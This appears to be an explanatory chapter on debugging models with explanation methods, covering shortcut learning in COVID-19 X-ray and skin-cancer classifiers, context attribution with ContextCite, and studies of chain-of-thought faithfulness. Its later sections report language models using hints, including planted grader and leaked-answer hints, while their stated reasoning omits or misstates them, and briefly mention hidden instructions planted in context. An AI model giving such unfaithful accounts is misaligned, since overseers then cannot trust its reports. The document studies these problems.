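In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose a benchmark that includes this comparison, but they haven't yet run it. The benchmark covers reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward.

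The researchers would plant a fault in an agent and give it to a language model that can write and run code. The language model would also receive one explanation method, which it could use as often as it liked within a fixed budget, and would then try to repair the agent. The repair score is

(performance after repair − performance when broken) / (performance when sound − performance when broken)

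with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. If a sound agent earns 100 points, the broken one earns 40 and the repaired one earns 85, the score is 0.75.

Each method's main result is its gain over the same language model working without any explanation. If the language model scores 0.70 alone and 0.75 with the method's explanations, the gain is 0.05. In a third version of the task, the language model receives a plain description of the fault. Its score there is a rough upper limit and shows how much of the difficulty lies in making the repair once the cause is known.

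One of the planned faults makes an agent short-sighted. The agent moves around a grid where a large treasure is worth 10 points and a small one is worth 1. A setting called the discount factor multiplies a reward's value once for every step needed to reach it. With the normal factor of 0.99, a large treasure four steps away is worth 10 × 0.99⁴, or about 9.6, and a small one next to the agent is worth 0.99. With the faulty factor of 0.3, the large treasure is worth only 0.08 and the small one 0.3, so the agent chooses the small one. An attribution might correctly show that this choice depends on the nearby treasure without revealing that the discount factor is wrong.

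Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one explanation method will make repairs worse for at least one fault. They expect this to happen when a method reports a true symptom that isn't the cause, so the language model tries to fix the wrong problem. They would also report the score without its lower limit of 0, because with that limit a repair that makes the agent worse would score the same as one that does nothing.

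The paper cites earlier results that give reasons for both optimism and caution. In a 2021 experiment by Olson and others, an agent played Space Invaders but couldn't see the position of its own ship. After non-experts saw counterfactual versions of game scenes, the share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%. In *AuditBench* (2026), tools that did well when tested alone often failed to help an automated investigator of language models.

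The proposed scores would have limits. A language model reads numbers and text differently from a person looking at a heat map, so a method that helps one might not help the other. The model may also recognise standard bugs from its training data, so Rachum and colleagues plan to include some new combinations of faults. A method's score would also depend partly on how well its instructions are written. Since the researchers choose the faults by hand, the benchmark would leave out many that occur in practice, such as errors in the data pipeline or differences between the software used for training and afterwards.

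## A COVID-19 X-ray classifier that failed at other hospitals

In 2020, many research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated whether such networks rely on spurious signals, also called shortcuts. Unlike the researchers who planted hospital tags, they didn't know in advance what the networks had learned. DeGrave's doctoral dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), contains a full version of the study and a later audit of skin cancer classifiers.

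### The drop in performance

Many of the published networks were trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave and colleagues built a dataset the same way. They combined 408 positive X-rays from GitHub-COVID, a collection taken mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, with 112,120 negative X-rays from a single American hospital. A network trained on this data can classify the images almost perfectly by recognising their source from the lettering, the cropping or the way patients stood.

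They also built a second dataset that they expected to have fewer shortcuts. All of its images came from one region of Spain, with 96,270 negatives from a hospital in Valencia and 1,596 positives from several hospitals in the same regional system.

They trained a standard type of network, DenseNet-121, on each dataset and tested it on new images from the same sources and on images from the other dataset:

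| Training data | AUC on the same sources | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I (papers and an American hospital) | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II (one Spanish region) | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the first network lost about half its advantage over guessing, and the second lost more. The team tried six other versions, including three that other researchers had designed or adapted for COVID-19. All had AUCs of at least 0.94 on data from their own sources and between 0.57 and 0.80 on the other dataset.

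The drop could also have occurred because the two datasets defined a positive case differently. An X-ray printed in a paper probably shows signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a person can test positive with clear lungs. To check this, the team retrained the network on Dataset II and counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. The AUC on Dataset I rose from 0.70 to 0.74, so most of the gap remained. Simpler models, which some researchers think are less prone to learning shortcuts, didn't close it either.

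This left shortcuts as the best explanation. But the test results alone couldn't identify which features of the images the networks were using.

### Heat maps that marked the lungs and the lettering

To find out, the team used Expected Gradients, an attribution method that extends integrated gradients from one reference image to many. The attribution to pixel i of image x is

φ_i(x) = average over x′ and α of [ (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f(x′ + α·(x − x′)) / ∂x_i ]

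Here x′ is a random reference image, in this case a COVID-negative X-ray from the training data, and α is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets a point on the path from x′ to x.

The maps often highlighted laterality markers, the letters on an X-ray that show which side is left or right. The style of these markers differed between the sources of positive and negative images. The maps also highlighted arrows from published figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. On one positive image, the brightest areas were the two bottom corners, and on another, the map highlighted only the diaphragm. DeGrave and colleagues note that radiologists don't routinely use these areas to assess COVID-19.

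However, some maps also highlighted the lungs, as one would expect from a network that detects disease, so the network could have been using both the disease and the markers. A map shows which pixels influenced the network but not why. When it highlights a lung, the network might be responding to cloudy patches caused by COVID-19 or to the contrast typical of one source. The experiments with planted tags also showed that maps can highlight a conspicuous tag even when a model doesn't use it.

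The team checked that the maps pointed to influential pixels. In 100 images that the network had classified as negative, they took the 10% of pixels with the largest attributions and replaced them with the matching pixels from an average positive image. This changed the output significantly more than replacing random pixels did. The result supports the maps as a whole, but the test didn't measure the effects of markers and lungs separately.

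The number of maps also matters. According to DeGrave, several groups that trained on similarly mixed sources published only one to three maps each and reported no sign of shortcuts. DeGrave's team instead sampled 100 images from each dataset and recorded whether each map highlighted a marker. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes another COVID-19 study, by Bassi and Attux, that found dataset bias even though its heat maps matched areas that radiologists consider important. Sensible-looking maps are therefore weak evidence that a network is free of shortcuts.

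### Turning a negative image into a positive one

The next step was to generate altered X-rays and see what had changed. The team used a CycleGAN, which trains two image generators together. Generator G turns a negative X-ray X into one that looks positive, and generator F turns a positive X-ray Y into one that looks negative. Two further networks, called discriminators, try to tell the generated images from real ones, and the generators learn to fool them. The training also penalises

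average |F(G(X)) − X| + average |G(F(Y)) − Y|

This term is small if converting an image and then converting it back restores the original. It discourages the generators from replacing the patient's X-ray with an unrelated one.

The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, which fits the signs of COVID-19 that radiologists look for. They also often added or removed markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders.

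The CycleGAN learns from the two groups of images without using the classifier, so these changes show what distinguishes the groups, but the classifier might use only some of those differences. DeGrave and colleagues therefore ran the classifiers on the generated images. Measured against the original labels, the AUC fell from about 0.99 to 0.14 on one dataset and 0.11 on the other. An AUC of 0.11 means that in 89% of pairs of one converted negative and one converted positive, the classifier gave the converted negative the higher score.

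The generators had thus changed most of what the classifiers used. But they changed the lungs, markers and borders together, so the reversal doesn't show whether the classifiers relied on signs of disease, shortcuts or both.

### Exchanging the markers and moving the shoulders

To distinguish between these possibilities, the team edited one feature at a time. They swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. They also copied the shoulder region of negative X-rays to the top corners, because the shoulders tended to sit higher in positive images.

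They measured the output in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of COVID-19. The table adds the corresponding probabilities.

| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative image receives the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 1 in a million | 50% |
| positive image receives the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
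| shoulders moved up in a negative image | −11.24 | −4.77 | 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% |
| shoulders moved up in a second negative image | −8.75 | −3.33 | 1 in 6,300 | 3.5% |

Changing a marker moved the prediction for the negative image from almost certainly healthy to about a 50% chance of COVID-19. This is strong evidence that the output depended on the marker, since the lungs were unchanged. The prediction for the positive image stayed clearly positive with the other marker, so something else in the image, either disease or another shortcut, was enough for that prediction. The shoulder edits support the hypothesis that the network used the patient's position, but neither edit would have changed the diagnosis at a threshold of 50%.

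Pasting anything into an X-ray could change a network's output, so DeGrave and colleagues repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. They calculated the p-value as (r + 1)/(1,000 + 1), where r is the number of random patches that had a larger effect than the real edit. The reported p-values imply that r was 0 for the positive image with the exchanged marker, 4 for the negative image, and 4 and 6 for the two shoulder edits. The control matters most for the shoulder edits, because copying shoulders to the corners produces an X-ray that no patient could have.

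The team then repeated both edits on random samples of 20 X-rays. The test statistics imply that, on every image, the real edit had a larger effect than the average random patch. This comparison is less strict than the single-image one, because the random patches' effects can partly cancel out when averaged.

The shoulders also show how a single heat map can miss a shortcut. The map of the unedited negative image didn't highlight them, but the map of the edited image did once they were in the top corners, a position the network apparently associated with positive cases. The team came to suspect the shoulders by comparing the maps of positive and negative images. A developer who looked only at the negative image would have had no reason to suspect them.

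### What a test at another hospital can miss

The external test revealed a serious fault before anyone computed a heat map. A test on images from the original sources would not have shown it. But an external test detects only the shortcuts that stop working at the new hospital.

Two properties of the COVID-19 data illustrate the difference. An X-ray beam can pass through the chest from front to back (an AP image) or from back to front. The patient's sex is the other property. Their frequencies in the four image collections were:

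| | Dataset I, negative source | Dataset I, positive source | Dataset II, negative source | Dataset II, positive source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP images | 40.0% | 26.0% | 4.7% | 58.1% |
| women | 43.5% | 35.8% | 50.9% | 43.2% |

In Dataset I, an AP image is more likely to be negative, while in Dataset II it is much more likely to be positive. A network that learned this association from one dataset would do worse in an external test on the other. Men are more common among the positives in both datasets, so using sex as a shortcut would improve a network's results on both.

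To test whether the networks could detect these properties, DeGrave and colleagues retrained them to predict each one. The retrained networks were almost perfect, with AUCs of at least 0.94 even on the other dataset, so the team judged that the COVID-19 classifiers probably use this information too. Half of the classifiers' performance came from shortcuts that failed on external data, and some of the rest probably came from shortcuts that still worked there. The team concluded that only a minority of the performance reflected real signs of COVID-19.

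That conclusion is plausible but less certain than the result for the markers. A network that can learn to recognise sex doesn't necessarily use sex to predict COVID-19. The signs of sex are spread across the whole X-ray, so the team couldn't swap them between images as they had swapped the letters, and a heat map wouldn't clearly show them.

The network learned shortcuts because its positive and negative X-rays came from different places. The team had identified that risk from how earlier papers described their data, so a developer could have spotted it without any explanation method. The external test had only implied that the network used shortcuts. The attributions showed some of the differences between the sources that it used, and the edits confirmed them.

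### Cropping out the letters and collecting better data

DeGrave and colleagues cropped every X-ray to its central 75%, which cut off the lettered markers, and retrained the networks. Performance on the other dataset didn't improve significantly, which suggests that the markers weren't the main problem.

This doesn't contradict the results of the marker edits, because the retrained networks may have learned other shortcuts. The team suggests several, including the size of the lungs relative to the image, the position of the shoulder blades, and the overall brightness.

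Removing text worked better in a study of arm X-rays by Yi and colleagues. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that covering the labels increased the AUC to 0.857 and moved the network's attention from the labels to the bones. A network given only the labels had an AUC of 0.638, so the labels carried some information about which arms were abnormal. The labels may have been the main shortcut in that data, while the COVID-19 images had many others.

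For COVID-19, better data helped more than cropping. The team built a third dataset by keeping the Spanish positives and replacing the negatives with 3,086 X-rays from the same hospitals and period. This dataset had about a twentieth as many images as Dataset II, but training on it raised the AUC on Dataset I from 0.70 to 0.80. On new images from its own sources, the network scored 0.79, far below the 0.995 of the network trained on Dataset II. The lower score was more realistic, since it nearly matched the result on Dataset I.

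The team also compared the two networks' heat maps for 21 positive X-rays and judged that the new network relied less on shortcuts in 19 of them. In the other two, it gave more weight to a gas bubble in the stomach or to a medical device. The AUC of 0.80 could still partly reflect shortcuts that work at both places, so better data reduced the problem but may not have removed it.

If cropping had been the only test, a developer could easily have mistaken the unchanged AUC after this failed repair for proof that the markers were irrelevant.

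### Changes that the generator makes on its own

An image generator may change features that the classifier doesn't use. For example, it might blur fine details in every image, and a developer could mistake the blur for something the classifier uses. The CycleGAN could have this problem because it trains without the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues partly acknowledge this, describing the features the CycleGAN changed as approximately a superset of those the classifiers used. They rely on the direct edits to show that particular features matter.

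In the later audit of skin cancer classifiers, the team dealt with the problem while training the generators. They examined five systems, including two smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless spots that resemble it. For each system, they trained generators to produce one version of a photograph that the classifier labeled benign and another that it labeled malignant. Their method, Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, includes the classifier in the training. The original version could still change irrelevant features, so the team modified it to change a feature only when doing so moved the classifier's output in the intended direction.

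The team compared the benign and malignant versions of each image with each other instead of with the original photograph, because a quirk that the generator adds to every image should appear in both. They discarded pairs that contained visible artefacts or didn't fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold. They then put the remaining pairs in random order and removed information that could bias the two dermatologists, who independently recorded the differences within each pair.

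Darker pigmentation in the lesion was the most common difference for every system, and dermatologists also associate it with melanoma. But the systems also responded to hair, to brown spots on the surrounding skin and to a pink tint over the whole photograph. How often a difference appeared doesn't measure the size of its effect, because frequency also depends on how many photographs the feature is relevant to and how easily a dermatologist can see it.

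DeGrave and colleagues tested the pink tint directly by shifting the colour of 20,260 photographs and rerunning the classifiers. When images were pinker, a system called DeepDerm made more benign predictions and an app called Scanoma made more malignant ones, as the generated images had suggested. This is good evidence that the tint wasn't just a product of the generator. The team had no reliable way to edit most other features, such as irregular networks of pigment, so those findings depend more on the generator.

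They also used the generated images to examine individual errors. Scanoma had classified one benign lesion as malignant, apparently because of its dark colour and irregular pigment network. The dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy for the same reason. Scanoma misclassified another benign lesion partly because the surrounding skin lacked a net-like texture. That texture is probably irrelevant, so this error, unlike the first, suggests that the classifier learned something it shouldn't have.

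The malignant versions for one classifier often had darker skin around the lesion, which could mean that the classifier responds to skin tone or to lighting. The team changed the brightness of photographs to find out which, but the results depended on how they changed it, so the question remained open.

### Checking the data for shortcuts

DeGrave told Diagnostic Imaging that the COVID-19 networks in the study probably never reached patients, because doctors were diagnosing the disease with laboratory tests. DeGrave also said the team later came across reports of hospitals testing or using similar systems. It would be safer to find shortcuts in the data before training a diagnostic model on it.

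*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness or contrast. The researchers first certify that a detector works, then check whether it can separate the positive and negative images in a real dataset. An AUC significantly different from 0.5 means the shortcut is present. They found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists assembled, but neither in three datasets that medical professionals assembled.

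One of those three came from BIMCV, the Spanish project that also supplied both classes of DeGrave's third dataset. A negative result applies only to the shortcuts that the detectors can recognise. For example, a dataset's COVID-positive and COVID-negative images could be equally sharp but still have different markers. A positive result shows only that a shortcut is available, so a developer would have to edit the images to find out whether a particular model uses it.

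If the images already have labels for a suspected shortcut, a developer can also test the model without the images that contain it. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) did this with chest drains, the shortcut that Oakden-Rayner's team had found in pneumothorax models. On two large public collections of chest X-rays, performance fell when the test excluded images with drains. As with the original analysis, the drop alone doesn't prove that a model relies on drains.

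## Wrong answers from language models: prompt changes and stated reasons

When DeGrave's team swapped a marker between two X-rays, they could run the classifier just once on each version, because the same image always produced the same score. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next.

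The features of a prompt are different too. They are tokens, sentences or longer passages, and have no average value that could replace them. Deleting the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, and deleting a whole sentence may leave a later "it" with nothing to refer to. If the answer then changes, the developer can't tell whether the missing information or the damaged text caused the change. A placeholder avoids some of this damage, but the model may react to the placeholder itself. A replacement that keeps the text natural is often better. In the program that picked a random number, for example, the investigators renamed the parameters max and min instead of deleting them.

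### Separating an effect from luck

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 20 of 50 runs. The developer edits one sentence of the prompt, and the model is now right in 35 of 50 runs. (The numbers are invented.) The success rate has risen from 0.40 to 0.70, and the usual 95% interval for the difference is

0.30 ± 1.96 · √(0.40 · 0.60/50 + 0.70 · 0.30/50) = 0.30 ± 0.19

or about 0.11 to 0.49. Zero lies outside the interval, so the edit probably helped, but the improvement could be small or very large. With 10 runs of each prompt and the same success rates, the interval would run from −0.12 to 0.72, and the edit might have done nothing.

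One run of each prompt is even weaker evidence. Developers usually start from a wrong answer they have seen, and in this example, rerunning the original prompt would give a right answer 40% of the time. An edit with no effect would therefore also look like a repair 40% of the time. If a developer tests 20 useless edits, the chance that at least one of the 95% intervals excludes zero is about 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The most promising edit therefore needs a second test with new runs.

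Developers can reduce the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable token at every step. But this hides how probable the other tokens were. An edit that raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 45% might leave the output unchanged, while a trivial edit could change it if two answers were almost equally probable. Running one prompt 50 times, at any temperature, provides evidence only about that prompt. To show that a phrase causes errors more generally, the developer has to change it in many prompts.

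### Attributing an answer to passages of the prompt

Many prompts include a context, meaning documents or other text that the model should use to answer a question. Testing every sentence of a long context by hand would be slow. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, describe an attribution method that works in four steps:

1. Split the context into d sources, usually sentences.
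2. Choose a random subset of the sources to keep, with every subset equally likely, and delete the rest.
3. Calculate the probability that the model would produce its original answer from the remaining text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for n subsets, and fit a linear model to the results.

The third step doesn't require repeated sampling. The method keeps the original answer fixed and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, so it needs access to those probabilities. Let v_j be 1 if source j stays and 0 if it goes, and let f(v) be the resulting probability. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so the linear model predicts the log odds instead:

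log( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ) ≈ b + w_1·v_1 + … + w_d·v_d

The fit uses the lasso, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty of λ·Σ|w_j| and sets many of the weights to exactly zero. The remaining weights are the attributions. The penalty suits this task because a statement often depends on only a few sentences. In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica came with 98 sentences of context, and 32 random deletions were enough to identify the two sentences mainly responsible for the answer.

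ContextCite is similar to LIME, but it weights all subsets equally instead of giving more weight to those near the original. On average, half of the sources are missing from each subset, so its scores describe how the model behaves on much shorter texts than the one that led to the error. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that researchers have used the same kind of linear model to attribute behaviour to training examples and model components.

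Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores in two ways. They deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sources and measured how far the log probability of the original answer fell. They also made new random deletions, added up the scores of the remaining sources, and calculated the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities. They ran the tests on two small models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries. The rank correlations were high, and with 32 deletions per answer, ContextCite matched or beat every simpler method tested, including deleting one source at a time and using the model's attention weights. The second test used the same kind of random deletion as the fitting, so it doesn't guarantee that the scores predict the effect of a particular edit.

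An invented case shows how they can fail to. A model says that a shop accepts returns for 30 days, although the period is now 14. Two outdated passages, A and B, both give 30 days, and either is enough to produce the wrong answer. The linear fit below uses no penalty:

| Passages kept | Log odds of "30 days" | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 4.5 |
| only A | 3 | 1.5 |
| only B | 3 | 1.5 |
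| neither | −3 | −1.5 |

Deleting either passage alone from the full context changes nothing, so testing one deletion at a time would suggest that neither matters. The linear fit identifies both, giving each a weight of 3, but it wrongly predicts that deleting one would lower the log odds by 3. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ContextCite as an approximation to the scores from single deletions, but the two give different results here. A developer should therefore try deleting the highest-scoring passages together as well as separately.

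ContextCite scores passages in the context by how much they contributed to a statement, whether or not they support it. If the model misread a sentence, that sentence should get a high score even though no passage supports the answer. If no passage gets a high score, the model may have relied on something it learned in training. A clearer document might fix the first kind of error, and a better prompt or more training might fix the second. The scores can therefore help a developer decide what to change, but they don't show how the model misread the sentence.

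Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite on a planted fault. They hid instructions in the context that made the model give an undesirable answer, and ContextCite ranked those instructions first more than 95% of the time. Like the tag on the X-rays, this fault was concentrated in one place. In another experiment, Llama-3-8B answered questions better when it received only the highest-scoring sources instead of the whole context. Some of that improvement may have come from having less text to search.

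### Reasoning that the model writes itself

Language models can also produce explanations in words. Many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers train reasoning models specifically to produce long chains. A developer who reads one after a wrong answer is using it as a local post-hoc explanation, and can test it as such. Unlike a heat map, though, a chain of thought is part of the model's input when it generates the answer, so it can influence the output it seems to explain.

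The standard test asks a model a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, researchers conclude that it used the hint and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they added features such as an expert's suggested answer or a pattern in the positions of the answers in sample questions, and that these systematically changed the models' answers but weren't mentioned in their reasoning.

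Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the test to two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that included it. When reinforcement learning led models to use hints more often, the models still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

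Young repeated the test in early 2026 on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, so each switch was an error with an apparently known cause. The table covers the 10,276 switches that followed a hint in words. The last two columns show how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint, according to two methods.

| Claim in the hint | Switches | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Judged by keywords and a panel |
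|---|---|---|---|
| the model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| a Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| metadata lists this answer in the key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| the automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth hint moved the target answer to position A without adding any text, and caused only 186 switches. Based on Claude Sonnet 4's judgements, the overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used for each token explained little of the variation.

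These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but they don't show that models have become more open. DeepSeek-R1 appeared in both studies and scored 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a different standard of judgement.

The test for whether a model used a hint also has a weakness, because any change to a prompt can shift a close decision. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, at a temperature of zero. Suppose an irrelevant sentence would have moved 2% of a model's answers to the target option, and the hint moved 20%. A tenth of the switches would then have nothing to do with the hint's content, and reasoning that left the hint out might be accurate in those cases. Repeated runs with the hint, without it, and with irrelevant text would help to measure how often this happens.

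In a simple keyword count, hints appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression. However, the prompt asked the model to select one option, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, whatever its content. Developers can therefore benefit from reading the full trace if it is available, because the explanation in the answer may omit the part that matters.

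### What counts as mentioning a hint

The last two columns of the table differ most for the professor's opinion. Keywords and a panel of three language models found acknowledgement in 97.3% of those cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 53.9%. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) attributes the gap mainly to two different standards. A keyword search checks whether the hint appears in the text, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the stated reasoning depended on it. A chain of thought that mentions that a professor favours C, but then chooses C for a chemical reason, would pass the keyword search but might not count as acknowledgement under Claude Sonnet 4's standard.

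The two methods agreed on 56.5% of the professor cases, hardly more than they would by chance. A common measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two methods judged independently, each keeping its own overall rates. This makes p_e 0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461, or about 0.537, so κ is only 0.06. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

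The choice of method can also reverse a comparison between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 by keywords and panel, with 98.9%, but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's judgement, with 68.3%. Young concludes that rates from studies with different methods can't be compared meaningfully. To find out whether a new model explains its errors better than an old one, a developer has to use the same hints and the same judge for both.

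### Incomplete reasons and false ones

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests don't distinguish between leaving out an influence and giving a false account. A short text can't list everything that affected an answer, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete but otherwise correct.

To test this, they generated 128 responses to each question and looked only at those that gave the hinted answer. They then estimated the chance that at least one of k such responses would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 90% at k = 16 for gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, but stayed below 50% for two small Llama models. When the hint was in metadata or in a visual pattern of black squares, sampling more responses barely raised the chance for any of the three models.

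Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incompleteness. But the chance of at least one mention rises with k even when mentions are rare. If each response independently mentions the hint with a probability of 13%, the chance for 16 responses is

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89%

Someone who reads a single response would still miss the hint 87% of the time. Developers can look for hypotheses simply by sampling many wrong answers and reading all of the reasoning, but this works only for influences that sometimes appear in the reasoning.

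Their second argument is that reasoning can transmit a hint's influence without naming it. Let x be the original prompt and x_h the prompt with the hint. Let c and c_h be the reasoning that the model writes for each, and let p be the probability of the hinted answer. They calculate two effects:

direct effect = average of [ p(x_h, c) − p(x, c) ]

indirect effect = average of [ p(x, c_h) − p(x, c) ]

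The direct effect measures the change from adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the old reasoning. The indirect effect measures the change from keeping the original prompt but inserting the reasoning written under the hint's influence. For example, with invented values of 0.10 for p(x, c), 0.30 for p(x_h, c) and 0.45 for p(x, c_h), the direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35. In the experiments with the three small models, the indirect effect of the professor's opinion differed significantly from zero on every dataset, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor.

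This is good evidence that the reasoning influenced the answer, but not that it was an accurate account of where the answer came from. A persuasive but invented argument for C would also raise the probability of C. The omission matters for debugging in either case, because a developer who reads the argument would try to correct the chemistry when the mention of the professor caused the error.

Another weakness of the study is the language model used to judge whether a chain mentioned the hint. Its labels matched the researchers' own 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated some of their other tests on chains without any of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions, which partly addresses this concern.

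### Predicting the next answer from the stated reason

A more favourable test asks whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 language models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and collected an answer and an explanation for each. Five other language models then predicted the first model's answer about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The similar cases came from real records that differed in no more than two features, which avoided impossible combinations like the pregnant man. The score is

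(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. A score of 100% would mean perfect prediction.

Explanations from all 18 models helped. The scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the result isn't limited to small or old systems. Mayne and colleagues consider this approach more durable than hint tests, which stop working when hints no longer mislead models.

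However, most of the improvement came from having any plausible explanation, even one from another model. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the GPT-5 family's score fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The models' own explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which suggests that they contained some information about the model that the other models' explanations lacked.

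Some explanations misled the predictors. In about 6% to 15% of the predictions, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although under that principle it should have continued again.

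Each model answered each question only once, so some apparent contradictions may be chance. To measure the effect of chance for Qwen3-32B, the researchers sampled many answers to every question. Even a predictor who always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored only 77.8%. The actual explanations scored 35.6%, so randomness accounts for some of the shortfall but not most of it. Running both versions of a question repeatedly can help a developer check whether a contradiction like the one with the car is chance.

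For the census data from the earlier section, one of the seven datasets, explanations were more often misleading when the changed feature was education or occupation than when it was sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had difficulty describing how they used the relevant features and weren't hiding a bias.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations helped people, as well as language models, predict a model's answers to altered questions. Without an explanation, both tended to assume that the model would repeat its original answer. Explanations reduced this tendency most clearly when the original answer was wrong, which is the case a developer cares about. The size of the benefit depended on how the questions were altered. *Explanations are a Means to an End* values an explanation by the decisions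 it improves. By that standard, the value of these explanations for debugging remains an open question, because neither study tested repairs.

### Explanations that a test could refute

GPT-5.2's stated principle was at least specific enough for an experiment to contradict it, which Lee and colleagues require of an explanation used for debugging. Developers choose a repair because they expect it to have a certain effect, so an explanation that is compatible with every possible result can't help them choose.

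In the example of the shop's return policy, one explanation is that the model copied the period from the outdated passages. This can be tested by changing 30 to 45 in both passages, which should produce the answer "45 days". If the answer stays at 30, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. The explanation that the model weighed the context as a whole cannot be tested, because no result would count against it. Lee and colleagues build on a 2020 paper by Leavitt and Morcos, who criticised heat maps and similar displays for encouraging intuitions without committing anyone to a testable claim.

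An explanation can pass one test and still be wrong. In the three-feature formula, two incompatible explanations each predicted an edit that corrected the output exactly. Lee and colleagues accept that falsifiability isn't sufficient, and also require that an explanation be reproducible and predict behaviour on new kinds of input.

### What prompt edits can't show about the computation inside

Every test so far compares inputs with outputs. A program that computes (a + b)² and one that computes a² + 2ab + b² take different steps but return the same number for every a and b, so no inputs can distinguish them. Two language models can likewise behave the same on every tested prompt for different internal reasons, but differ on an untested one. For example, renaming max and min did not show whether the model had worked out the correct range and then overridden it, or had never worked it out.

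To look for such differences inside the model, Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate calculations into the tokens it would be most likely to output if it stopped there. Words related to the hint, such as "professor", appeared among the top candidates even when the written reasoning never contained them. In one small Llama model, the signal was strongest between layers 20 and 25. This indicates that information about the hint was present in those layers, but not that the model used it there.

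In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate into words what happens across the model's layers at each token of the reasoning. They then train a classifier on the resulting features to detect unfaithful reasoning. They argue that methods based on outputs can detect such reasoning but are limited in explaining how it develops during generation.

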